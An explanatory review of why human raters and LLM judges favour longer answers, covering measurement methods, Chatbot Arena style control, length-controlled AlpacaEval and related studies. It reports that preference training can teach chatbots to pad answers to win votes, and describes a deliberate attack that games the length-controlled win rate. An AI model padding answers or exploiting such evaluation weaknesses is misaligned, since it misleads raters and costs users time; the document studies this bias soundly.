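# Why human annotators and LLM judges prefer longer answers

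## What it means to prefer a longer answer, and how it is measured

Length preference is the tendency of a rater, given two answers to the same question, to pick the longer one more than half the time. Both people and language models used as raters show it. Some of this preference is sensible, because a longer answer often contains more of what the asker wanted. Preferring the longer answer when it is no better is called length bias, or verbosity bias in many papers. Developers use raters' choices to rank and train chatbots, so if raters reward padding (words that add no new relevant information), chatbots learn to pad.

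### Who compares what

The evidence comes almost entirely from pairwise comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Chatbot Arena, a public website that began as a UC Berkeley research project and is now called Arena, collects these choices from its visitors. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the site reveals which models they were only after the visitor votes (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

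Records of such choices are called preference data. Developers use them to rank models and to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and scores the answer's quality with a single number. Training raises the scores of answers that raters chose and lowers the scores of those they rejected. If two answers score $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a rater prefers the first is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a gap of 1 gives about 73 per cent. This formula, the Bradley–Terry model, dates from 1952 and also underlies most chatbot rankings. Developers then train the chatbot itself to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score answers or choose between them, as a cheaper substitute for a human rater.

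Human raters include crowdworkers, experts and chatbot users. Crowdworkers do small rating tasks for pay on an online platform, usually without training in the subject. Experts are chosen for their education or subject knowledge, though each study sets its own standard. Chatbot users rate answers while using the chatbot. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes raters who use a data-labelling company's own chat application. Nearly nine in ten have a college degree, but nobody matched them to the questions they judged. Their median age is 31, and about 60 per cent took part in three comparisons or fewer.

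*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the kind of pair that annotators and LLM judges compare. To a question about the health benefits of regular exercise, one answer is "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The other is four times as long, at 41 words, and makes the same three points in heavier language, such as "muscular fortification" for stronger muscles. The paper presents the longer answer as an example of verbosity, but it isn't all padding, because it also mentions jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day, and the stress hormone cortisol.

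### Why a preference does not prove a bias

Suppose most raters pick the 41-word answer. Their votes alone don't show why. They may have wanted the 30-minute figure, which is a good reason. They may just like the look of a longer answer. Or they may have been unable to tell which answer was more accurate and taken the extra detail as a hint. In that case length served as a cue, a feature that is easy to see and that a rater uses to guess at one that is hard to see. How tempting a cue is depends on how much time, effort and knowledge a rater needs to find out whether an answer is correct and complete.

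Length and quality often have a common source. A model that writes out its reasoning on a hard problem produces a longer answer and is also more likely to get the problem right. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, gives this as an example of something its statistics could not rule out. Some of what people mean by quality, such as how much an answer covers, naturally tends to grow with length, while other parts, such as accuracy, do not. A rater who always picked the better answer would still show a length preference wherever the better answers were longer.

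So to measure length bias, a researcher has to hold quality constant while length varies. The usual measures differ mainly in how thoroughly they control for quality.

### Counting wins

The simplest measure is how often the longer answer in a pair wins. In Scale AI's data from 2025, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20 per cent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 per cent. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) The figures add up to less than 100 per cent, presumably because users could also call a tie. This is a large preference for length, but the measure holds only the prompt fixed, so the figures would look much the same if the wordier models on the platform were simply better.

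In an invented example, raters compare 100 pairs of answers and pick the longer one in 65, so the length preference is 65 per cent, 15 points above an even split. A careful checker finds that one answer is clearly better in 50 of the pairs. The raters picked the better answer in all 50, and it was the longer one in 38. In the other 50 pairs, the two answers are about equally good, and the raters picked the longer one in 27, or 54 per cent. The estimated length bias is 4 points, because it is based only on these pairs of similar quality.

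Even the 4-point difference is uncertain. With 50 pairs, the margin of error is about 14 points in either direction, and it would take about 600 evenly matched pairs to distinguish 54 per cent from chance. The checker's errors could also bias the figure. If the checker also favours long answers, it will rate padded ones "clearly better", those pairs will be dropped from the sample, and 54 will be too low. If it misses small but real advantages in the longer answers, 54 will be too high.

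### Correlating length with the verdict

A count does not reflect how much longer the longer answer was. To include this, researchers subtract answer B's length from answer A's in every pair and compute the Pearson correlation between this difference and the verdict. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) did this for 21 LLM judges, including several models released in early 2026. The judges evaluated MT-Bench, a benchmark with 2,391 comparisons that human experts had also judged, and saw each pair in both orders. All 21 coefficients were below 0.011. Norman and colleagues conclude that verbosity bias is small in current judges, at least with the one rating prompt they used.

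A correlation near zero does not show that a judge is indifferent to length, because the calculation does not control for other differences between the answers. For the same reason, a high correlation would not have proved a bias. If the longer answers in a benchmark happen to be slightly worse, a judge that rewards both quality and length can show no correlation at all. Any rater will also look indifferent to length if the test set consists of pairs of nearly equal length. A few very large gaps can dominate the result, because Pearson's formula treats a gap of 2,000 tokens as ten times a gap of 200, whereas a reader may respond to both in much the same way. With about 2,400 pairs, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.02, which is twice the largest value among the 21 judges, so ranking them by this figure would not be useful.

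### Rewriting the same answer

A more direct approach is to make the pairs instead of finding them. An expansion pair is an answer and a longer rewrite meant to add no new content. Both versions answer the same prompt with the same facts, so if raters choose the longer one more than half the time, that is length bias almost by definition.

The rewriting is the least reliable step, because language models usually do it, and a model told to change one thing tends to change others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE*. They took film reviews and scrambled the spelling of 30 per cent of the words, but only in reviews that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of that year, to rewrite the reviews that began with a vowel so that they no longer did, and vice versa, changing nothing else. The first letter of a review should not affect its reward.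 But GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, and the reward for one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Anyone who compared the original with the rewrite would have wrongly concluded that the reward model dislikes opening vowels.

Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting the review a second time. GPT-4o turns the first rewrite back into a review that begins with a vowel, and they compare the two rewrites. GPT-4o wrote both, and both have clean spelling. In the example, both score −5.6, so the false effect disappears. When Reber and colleagues increased the share of misspelt words, the estimates from raw averages and single rewrites moved further from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to it.

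Applied to length, the procedure for an answer $y$ that starts out long goes like this. The rewriter shortens it to $y_S$ and then lengthens $y_S$ again to $y_L$. With $R$ for the reward and $x$ for the prompt, the effect of length is the average of

$$R(x, y_L) - R(x, y_S)$$

and not of $R(x, y) - R(x, y_S)$. An answer that starts out short goes the other way, longer first and then shorter again.

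The proof that double rewriting gives the right average rests on two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must not interact with that of the feature under study. Spelling corrections meet the first assumption well, since GPT-4o makes them whatever the instruction. Length is harder because a model told to lengthen an answer may add an example or a bulleted list, one told to shorten it may drop a caveat, and a second rewrite cancels neither change. Double rewriting therefore removes differences in polish but can't guarantee that the answers have equal content. Reber and colleagues concede that there is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite and that somebody has to read the rewrites and judge them.

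On several of the top-scoring reward models of 2024, they found a much larger effect of length when they compared long and short answers in existing datasets than when they used double rewriting. They suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of the cruder method. The finding covers only a handful of models, now old, and no human raters, but it shows how much the measured effect can depend on the method.

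Bharadwaj and colleagues adopted the double rewrite in 2025 because plain correlation doesn't separate the effects of several features. Their measure, the skew rate, is the share of pairs in which a reward model or LLM judge favours the version with more of the feature. For length, they used 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and also had three people judge each pair. They compare the models' rate with the human rate rather than with 50 per cent, which is reasonable because expansions like the exercise answer do add some content. However, this comparison makes the human majority the standard of quality, and that majority may have a length bias of its own.

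### Subtracting length by regression

Rewritten answers are artificial, and each one requires a model call. Regression uses unmodified answers and estimates how much their length contributed to the verdicts.

The best-known example corrects AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark with 805 instructions. A model under test and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. An LLM judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the answers, and the model's score is its win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers had the same length as the baseline's. They fitted this formula to the judge's choices:

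$$P(m \text{ beats } b \text{ on } x) = \text{logistic}\left( \theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b} \tanh\left( \frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b))} \right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x \right)$$

Here $m$ is the model under test, $b$ is the baseline, $x$ is the instruction, and $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two answers. The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ represents the model's overall quality relative to the baseline. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction $x$, written $\gamma_x$.

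The middle term accounts for length. It divides the difference in length by the standard deviation of such differences, and the function tanh then squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. A gap of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, two become 0.96, and three become 0.995, so past a certain point extra words have almost no further effect. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$, estimated separately for each model, is the strength of the effect. For example, if $\phi$ were 0.5 (an invented value) and the answers were otherwise equal, a model whose answer was one standard deviation longer would win 59 per cent of the time, and making the answer even longer could not raise that above about 62 per cent.

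To calculate the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, as if the two answers to every instruction were equally long. This leaves only the model term and the instruction term inside the logistic function. They calculate the resulting probability for each instruction, then average these probabilities and express the result as a percentage.

They tested the correction by telling models to be brief or to give as much detail as possible. Compared with its own ordinary answers, a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo had a raw win rate of 22.9 per cent when told to be concise and 64.3 per cent when told to be verbose. The correction narrowed that range to between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Chatbot Arena's voters also prefer longer answers.

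The regression controls only for the variables in its formula, which include the model's general strength and the difficulty of the instruction but not the quality of the individual answer. If a model writes more on the questions where it has more to offer, the regression will attribute to length an effect that comes from substance. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a deliberate attack. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Nearly all the losses then coincided with very short answers, so the regression attributed them to length. The resulting set of answers had a raw win rate of 3.7 per cent and a "length-controlled" win rate of 25.9 per cent. The published version includes a penalty on large values of $\phi$, which reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2 per cent, still more than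 three times the raw figure.

### The same method on human votes

In August 2024 LMSYS applied the idea to the votes on Chatbot Arena under the name of style control. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each model a strength $\beta$. Style control adds terms for the visible features of the two answers:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\right)$$

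The four features $z$ compare two answers by length in tokens and by their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each feature is based on the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum. For length, this is $(\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B)/(\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B)$, which LMSYS then normalises. A difference of 20 tokens therefore produces a much larger value between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33 before normalising) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02).

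The group fitted the votes using length alone, formatting alone, and both together. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, refitted the model with emoji and emotional tone added. Its coefficients appear to be the latest the site has published.

| Feature | Length only, 2024 | Formatting only, 2024 | Both, 2024 | Both plus emoji and tone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
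| Length | 0.267 | – | 0.249 | 0.2381 |
| Lists | – | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.0201 |
| Headers | – | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.0290 |
| Bold text | – | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.0135 |

If "normalise" here means scaling each feature to a standard deviation of one, as it usually does, the 2025 coefficient implies that an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56 per cent of the votes between two equally strong models. The effect on any single vote is small, but over many thousands of votes it moved the rankings a good deal. Controlling for all four features in 2024 moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th, Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

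The fit removes the effects of each model's average strength and of formatting, but not whatever made a particular long answer better than a particular short one, so 0.2381 does not measure human length bias alone. LMSYS called its analysis observational and hoped to run randomised trials. The coefficient can also change with the kind of vote. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records in August 2025 that style had different effects on votes about search answers, and the site went back to the plain formula for that leaderboard while it studied why. In May 2026 Arena added further terms to the fit for votes cast during an ongoing chat, after finding that those voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the one they had been talking to.

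### Length and formatting travel together

The table also shows why length is hard to study alone. Answers with lists and headers tend to be longer, and most of the apparent preference for lists in these votes was associated with length. The coefficient for lists is 0.111 when the fit includes only formatting, but falls to 0.031 when length is added. Adding formatting lowers the coefficient for length only slightly, from 0.267 to 0.249.

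An experiment on either length or formatting therefore has to hold the other constant. A study that turns prose into bullet points should keep the word count the same, and one that lengthens answers should check that the rewriter hasn't added headings or otherwise changed the layout. In the vote data from Scale AI, users also favoured answers that took longer to load, even with length and formatting in the same regression. Longer answers take longer to stream onto the screen, so a study that pads an answer and shows it live changes the wait as well as the word count.

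## When length is evidence of a better answer

A rater who trusts length isn't necessarily making a mistake. There is a reasonable argument for doing so:

1. Among ordinary answers, longer ones more often cover what the asker wanted.
2. A rater cannot inspect everything in an answer.
3. So length should raise the rater's estimate of how good the answer is.

In the invented example of 100 pairs above, a rater who always picked the longer answer without reading either would have chosen the better one in 38 of the 50 pairs with a clear winner, or 76 per cent. That rule is useful when reading takes a lot of time or effort. Its value in practice depends on how closely length corresponds to content and how much the rater has left unread.

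### Do longer answers cover more?

Longer answers are more complete, though much of what they add is less important. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) compared how many critical and optional items language models included in their answers with and without a cue that the user likes brevity. The cue cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, from 478 words to 84. The share of critical items that its answers included fell from 88 to 70 per cent, and the share of optional items fell from 45 to 23 per cent. GPT-6 Luna's median answer fell from 162 words to 108, and its coverage fell by 3 percentage points for critical items and 7 for optional ones. Without the cue, Gemini's median answer was nearly six times as long, but its answers included only about a quarter more of the critical items.

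Length and quality are much more closely linked in legal documents. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 complete 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, "intermediate", "good" and "excellent". In all 30 tasks, the average length rose with each level, and the excellent version was typically about twice as long as the intermediate one. In 99.3 per cent of the pairs that practising lawyers compared, the longer document was also the one from the higher level. Some of this link comes from the study's design, because the instructions defined quality partly as completeness and depth of analysis.

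A longer answer can cover more without being more accurate. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, the winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones, yet preference scores were negatively associated with ratings for accuracy and harmlessness. Length is therefore a better guide to whether an answer is complete than to whether medical advice is safe.

### Estimating the part left unread

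The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study spent a median of 1.9 minutes on a comparison. In half the pairs, one document was at least 595 words longer than the other, which adds about two and a half minutes of reading at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. Each document came up in two comparisons, so the lawyers didn't have to read it afresh every time, but many of them probably skimmed. Yang and colleagues suggest that the comparisons may have been quick partly because the lawyers used shortcuts such as favouring the longer document.

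For a rater who has skimmed, length is evidence about the unread part. Suppose an answer has $L$ words, and the rater has read $n$ of them and found $k$ relevant points. If the unread text of ordinary answers contains $r$ relevant points per word, a sensible estimate of the total is

$$\hat{q} = k + r\,(L - n)$$

Length affects the estimate of coverage only through $L - n$, the number of unread words. Once the rater has read the whole answer, $L - n$ is zero and length adds nothing to the estimate. Length could still be evidence of whether the points are correct or how much effort went into them, but those are separate inferences.

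A rater who credits an answer's content and then also credits its length counts the same evidence twice. Suppose answer A makes 4 relevant points in 200 words, and answer B makes 3 in 500 words, 2 of them in the first 200. Suppose also that the rater has learned from experience to expect about half a point per 100 words of unread text.

| What the rater does | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Choice |
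|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at length | 1 | 2.5 | B |
| Reads the first 200 words of each | 4 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | A |
| Reads everything | 4 | 3 | A |
| Reads everything, then adds credit for length | 4 + 1 = 5 | 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 | B |

The last rater did all the reading and still reached the same verdict as the one who read nothing.

Raters may not reward every extra word. The lawyers seem to have responded to which of two legal documents was longer, and much less to how much longer it was. They chose the higher-level document, which was nearly always the longer one, 64 per cent of the time when the gap in length was in the smallest quarter, 67 and 71 per cent in the middle two quarters, and 66 per cent in the largest.

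### When the extra words hold less than expected

The estimate also goes wrong if the rater assumes too high a value for $r$. Padding has an $r$ of zero, but a rater who hasn't read the text can't know that it is padding. For some questions, $r$ is close to zero whoever writes the answer. A user who asks when Bradley and Terry published their model needs only "1952" and perhaps a sentence of context, so a fifth paragraph would almost certainly add nothing useful.

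A rater's sense of $r$ comes from experience, which may be mostly with human writers. People spend time on every sentence they write, so they have a reason to stop when they run out of things to say. A language model has no such reason, and if training on preference data has rewarded length, its answers can get longer without a matching increase in content. Raters who keep their old value of $r$ will then overestimate how much the unread part contains.

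Yang and colleagues tested what happens when a model is told how long a document should be. They kept each excellent document and had the model write a new version of the lower-level one to a word target that reversed the difference in length. If the lower-level document had been 800 words shorter than the excellent one, the new version was about 800 words longer. Twelve of the original lawyers repeated 300 of their earlier comparisons with the new versions. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent.

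To divide the original advantage into two parts, they assumed that being longer had helped the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it. With $Q$ for everything other than length,

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

where $L$ now stands for the contribution of length to the win rate. Solving the two equations gives 13.3 points for length and 7.0 for everything else, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the 20.3-point advantage. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the length part is wide, from 5.7 to 20.5 points. Nor does the result prove that the lawyers fell for padding. A model with room for another thousand words may use some of them for analysis that a lawyer wants, and Yang and colleagues say that their method cannot separate this from bias.

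### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that longer answers win because of the information they carry. They first circulated the work under another title, *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (2024), and most of its experiments use models from 2023 and 2024. They start from the win rate of a model $m$ against a baseline $b$, which is the share of instructions $x$ on which a rater $e$ finds $m$'s answer $z_m$ better than the baseline's answer $z_b$:

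$$\text{win rate of } m = \Pr_x\big(Q_e(z_m \mid x) > Q_e(z_b \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\Pr_x$ is the share of instructions that meet the condition. Hu and colleagues then split the quality $Q_e$ that the rater perceives into two parts:

$$Q_e(z|x) \propto D_e(z|x) + H_e(z|x)$$

$D_e$ is desirability, the probability that the rater finds the answer acceptable. It covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and by definition it doesn't depend on length. $H_e$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which normally grows with length. The formula is a hypothesis, not a fitted model. It adds a probability ($D_e$) to an entropy ($H_e$) without weights, and the experiments test only whether each part affects the win rate.

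Hu and colleagues measure information mass as conditional entropy, $H(Z|X) = H(X,Z) - H(X)$. In one description of the method, they convert instructions and answers into vectors and calculate how widely the vectors spread. In another, they use a language model to calculate the average uncertainty at each token. These are different quantities, and neither depends on whether the information was useful to the asker.

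Hu and colleagues ran the experiments on AlpacaEval, with the same preview version of GPT-4 Turbo as writer, baseline and judge, so the model's ordinary answers score 50 per cent by definition. To vary desirability, they told the model to write answers that were biased, self-contradictory, illogical, toxic or full of trivia and tangents, and in other runs to write especially relevant or logical ones. They regenerated the answers until length and entropy roughly matched those of the ordinary ones. All the bad versions scored well below 50 per cent, and the improved ones scored above it.

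The tangential answers had the same entropy as ordinary answers, but the judge marked them down for their off-topic anecdotes. "Information mass" therefore doesn't measure whether the information is what somebody wanted.

Hu and colleagues also came close to testing length alone by pasting the ordinary answer three times in a row, which tripled its length and added no information. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the tripled answers won less than half the time, so length alone did not determine its choices. Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, gave results consistent with GPT-4 Turbo's. The much smaller Llama3-8B gave the tripled answers a significantly higher win rate, and Hu and colleagues conclude that weaker models have a stronger length bias. That conclusion rests on two models from one family. Exact repetition is also about the easiest padding to spot, so a judge that catches it might still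 reward a wordy paraphrase.

Hu and colleagues varied information mass by asking either for answers with only the most important points or for thorough answers that covered every relevant aspect. The concise answers averaged 112 words and had a win rate of 16.0 per cent, compared with 373 words and 50 per cent for the ordinary answers and 488 words and 65.8 per cent for the detailed ones. They expected this result, but the prompts changed content and length together, so it doesn't show which of the two the judge rewarded.

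In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), LLM judges ranked several answers to the same medical questions. In one dataset, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after adjusting for which model wrote it and where it appeared in the list. In simulated six-turn consultations, the difference was 3.00 places. Longer answers may well have contained more of what the judges' rubric asked for, so their better ranks may partly reflect content rather than length itself.

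### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues propose a benchmark called AdapAlpaca as a remedy. It has five baseline answers to each instruction, instead of the one in AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo wrote all five, each in a different 200-word length band, and AdapAlpaca compares the answer being tested with the baseline in the same band. For example, a 500-word answer is compared with a baseline of 400 to 600 words.

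Before using these baselines, Hu and colleagues compared each set with AlpacaEval's original baseline, whose answers average 364 words.

| Band | Average words | Average entropy | Win rate against the original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 words | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

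Going from the first band to the second adds about 210 words and 0.071 of entropy, while going from the fourth to the fifth adds about as many words but only 0.012 of entropy. The $r$ in the earlier estimate therefore shrinks as the answer grows. The judge kept favoring longer answers up to about 700 words, nearly twice the length of the original baseline, and then the win rate dropped. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to lower desirability, such as less consistency. Their human annotators found slightly more redundancy in longer answers, but the average rose only from 1.33 to 1.57 on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (severe).

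Hu and colleagues also ran a human study with 25 professionals and researchers from the tech industry who knew language models well. Five people judged each pair, and their agreement was fairly high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66 to 0.74 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The table includes a third prompt, "Quality Enhancement", which Hu and colleagues wrote to raise both information mass and desirability.

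| Prompt | Humans, original baseline | GPT-4 Turbo, original baseline | Humans, matched baseline | GPT-4 Turbo, matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

In every row, matching the lengths brings the human win rate about halfway back to 50 per cent. So roughly half of the annotators' preference for or against the answers was associated with length, although that half includes the effect of any useful information in the extra words. The annotators also penalized concise answers more than GPT-4 Turbo did.

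Concise answers lost even to matched baselines, perhaps because the lowest length band is so wide. The concise answers averaged 112 words and the baselines 146, and a 30-word answer can be matched with a 190-word one. In the top band, the longer answer is at most 25% longer than the shorter one.

Hu and colleagues prefer AdapAlpaca to the length-controlled win rate of Dubois and colleagues because AdapAlpaca's figures lie within about one point of the human ones. For concise answers, the length-controlled rate was 35.2 per cent, while the human rate was 10.8. But this comparison is unfair, because the length-controlled rate uses a regression to estimate the result at equal lengths, whereas the people behind the 10.8 per cent compared answers of very different lengths. When people judged pairs matched for length, their win rates were much closer to the length-controlled ones, at 29.6 per cent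 versus 35.2 for concise answers and 56.0 versus 54.1 for detailed ones. The gap was still more than nine points for Quality Enhancement, where the human rate was 58.9 per cent and the length-controlled rate was 49.4.

AdapAlpaca also suggests how much length inflates the apparent benefit of training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on preference data without a separate reward model. It lengthened the answers of three sizes of Tülu 2, an open model from 2023, by roughly 40 per cent. Win rates on AlpacaEval rose by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Against baselines of matched length, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. Most of the improvement remained, but between a sixth and a third of the original gain depended on comparing the longer answers with a baseline of unchanged length.

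AdapAlpaca does not penalize long answers to questions that need only one line. In one example from Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo judged answers to a simple question and preferred a bloated one over AlpacaEval's baseline. AdapAlpaca would compare the bloated answer with an equally long baseline. That removes the reward for excess length but adds no penalty, because both answers are far longer than the question needs.

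### Rating an answer and using it

A length penalty would matter more to a user than to a rater. Hu and colleagues' baselines of 600 to 800 words did best with the judge, and they take nearly a minute and a half longer to read than the original ones. Raters have already read both answers by the time they vote, so they spend the same time whichever one they pick. A user whose chatbot has learned from those votes spends the extra minute and a half on every question. Unlike a rater, the user may also have to act on the answer, which can mean finding the two steps that matter in a list of twelve.

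A rater also loses nothing by failing to notice an omission, while someone who relies on one of the short answers in *Remembered as Brief* may miss a critical item. Because raters don't use the answers they rate, they could become too fond of long answers or too tolerant of incomplete ones. Determining which error is more common requires data.

Neither Hu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues measured whether the preferred answers were more useful, since their raters chose an answer but didn't use it for a task. A direct test would ask some people to choose between a short and a long answer, give other people one of the two to use in a task, and check whether the preferred answer led to faster or better work.

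In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 46 participants rated spoken answers, which listeners can't skim as readers skim text. Length still had a positive effect on the ratings, and adjusting for sound quality barely changed it. People may therefore prefer longer answers even when they have to spend more time listening to them, although these participants didn't have to use what they heard.

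Chatbot users who vote on answers to their own questions are closer to real use, because they at least wanted an answer. Scale AI's users voted this way and still strongly favoured longer answers, though they too could vote before trying the advice.

### A preference for information

People may prefer long answers because they want more information, in which case "bias" is the wrong word. Users' requests support this explanation. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 24 per cent of participants asked a chatbot at least once for a longer or more detailed response, and only 7 per cent asked for a shorter one. Those who asked for shorter responses more often than longer ones also gave length less weight when they judged other conversations. Their preferences about length were at least partly ones they could state and act on.

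Hu and colleagues partly support the reply. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as the judge, rejected tripled answers and off-topic ones, so it did not favor length without useful content in those cases. They did not show the same for people, because their human study used only prompts that changed length and information together. They also did not test fluent expansions that restate the same points in more words, which is the kind of padding that most needs testing. A study of this padding would need to pair answers with such expansions.

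Even a real preference for information can make a judge choose the wrong answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied models that judge answers about images. In one benchmark, the more informative answer was wrong in 32 per cent of the pairs, and the judges' accuracy was above 65 per cent. When the researchers rebalanced the benchmark so that the more informative answer was wrong in half the pairs, accuracy dropped to just above chance. A judge that always chose the more informative answer without looking at the image would have scored 68 per cent on the original benchmark and 50 per cent on the rebalanced one.

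## Length as a sign of effort, thoroughness and correctness

A rater who takes length as a good sign may be inferring that the author worked hard, covered everything, or is right. Careful human writing often has all three qualities, so people seldom need to distinguish them. The previous section's estimate of unread points concerned only coverage.

Suppose three people explain why Earth has seasons. A schoolchild spends an afternoon writing a 300-word essay that wrongly says Earth moves closer to the Sun in summer. A physics teacher takes five seconds to write "Because Earth's axis is tilted", which is correct but doesn't explain why a tilt makes July warmer than January in Europe. Someone else pastes in 300 words from an encyclopedia on the tilt, the angle of sunlight, the length of the day and the difference between the hemispheres. That answer is complete and correct but took almost no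 work.

A long chatbot answer is most like pasted text in the effort it takes, because a language model writes 300 words in a few seconds whether they are right or wrong.

Raters should also behave differently depending on which of the three inferences they make. If they reward effort, telling them that a long text took no time to write should weaken their preference for it. If they use length to guess how thorough an answer is, the preference should fade once they have read the answers in full. If they take length as a sign of correctness, the preference should fade when they can check the answer against a reliable source. Most existing studies ask people for only one kind of judgement, so each provides evidence about only some of these inferences.

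### Effort

Length can suggest quality through effort only if evaluators believe that a longer answer took more work and that more work tends to produce a better answer. Most of the psychology research concerns the second belief.

Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt (2004) called that link the effort heuristic. In three experiments, people gave higher ratings to work that they thought had taken longer. In the first, the researchers told some participants that a poem had taken 4 hours to write and told others that it had taken 18. The second used two abstract paintings, one said to have taken 4 hours and the other 26, with the figures swapped for half the participants. The third used a suit of armour and also varied how easily people could judge its quality. The supposed effort affected ratings more when quality was hard to judge. If the same holds for chatbot answers, raters should rely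 on signs of effort most when they can't evaluate the content.

The later evidence is weaker. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform. They found support for the painting result but not the poem result. They then ran a revised poem experiment on Prolific, another such platform, with mixed results. A replication database's entry on the original paper, *The effort heuristic*, lists the overall outcome as mixed. This weakens the case for applying the idea to chatbots, because the poem was the only piece of writing among the three objects and its result did not replicate consistently.

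People's beliefs about what makes work good also seem to affect how they judge it. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) prompted participants to think either that good art takes effort or that it takes talent. Participants inferred high quality from high effort only when they had been prompted to think about effort. A subtler change, having people judge either the quality of the work or the talent of the artist first, had a similar effect. A rater who believes that good answers get to the point would likewise have a reason to mark down long ones, and the order of the questions on a rating form might also affect the ratings.

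Signs of effort can even count against a piece of work. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used 20 drawings from a test of everyday, or "little-c", creativity, whereas most earlier studies used professional work. They report an "effort-derogation effect". A chatbot's reply to an everyday question is arguably more like those drawings than like a painting in a gallery, though it isn't very similar to either.

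Real effort isn't always a good guide to quality either. *Work More, Then Feel More* reports an experiment in which people wrote advertising slogans under conditions that demanded more or less effort. Those who had worked harder rated their own slogans higher, at 4.84 on average compared with 3.95. But 24 independent judges, who rated all 35 slogans on a scale from 1 to 7, gave the two groups nearly equal averages of 2.54 and 2.48. The sample is small, and a slogan leaves little room for extra work to show.

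There is much less evidence on whether people infer effort from length. Bell's *Can Irrelevant Quantity Information Influence Judgments of Productivity?* summarises the closest classic study, by Josephs, Giesler and Silvera (1994). Participants crossed out every letter c in five paragraphs and put the finished pages in an outbox. The researchers had attached some participants' pages to journals, so the same work made a thicker pile, and those participants rated their own productivity higher. In the fifth experiment, the effect appeared only when the pile was in full view as participants made their ratings.

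The thick pile is a fair analogue of a padded answer, since its bulk was visible but unrelated to how much work anyone had done. However, participants estimated only how much work they had done themselves. They weren't asked to rate its quality or to judge anyone else's work. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that people infer their own productivity from quantity.

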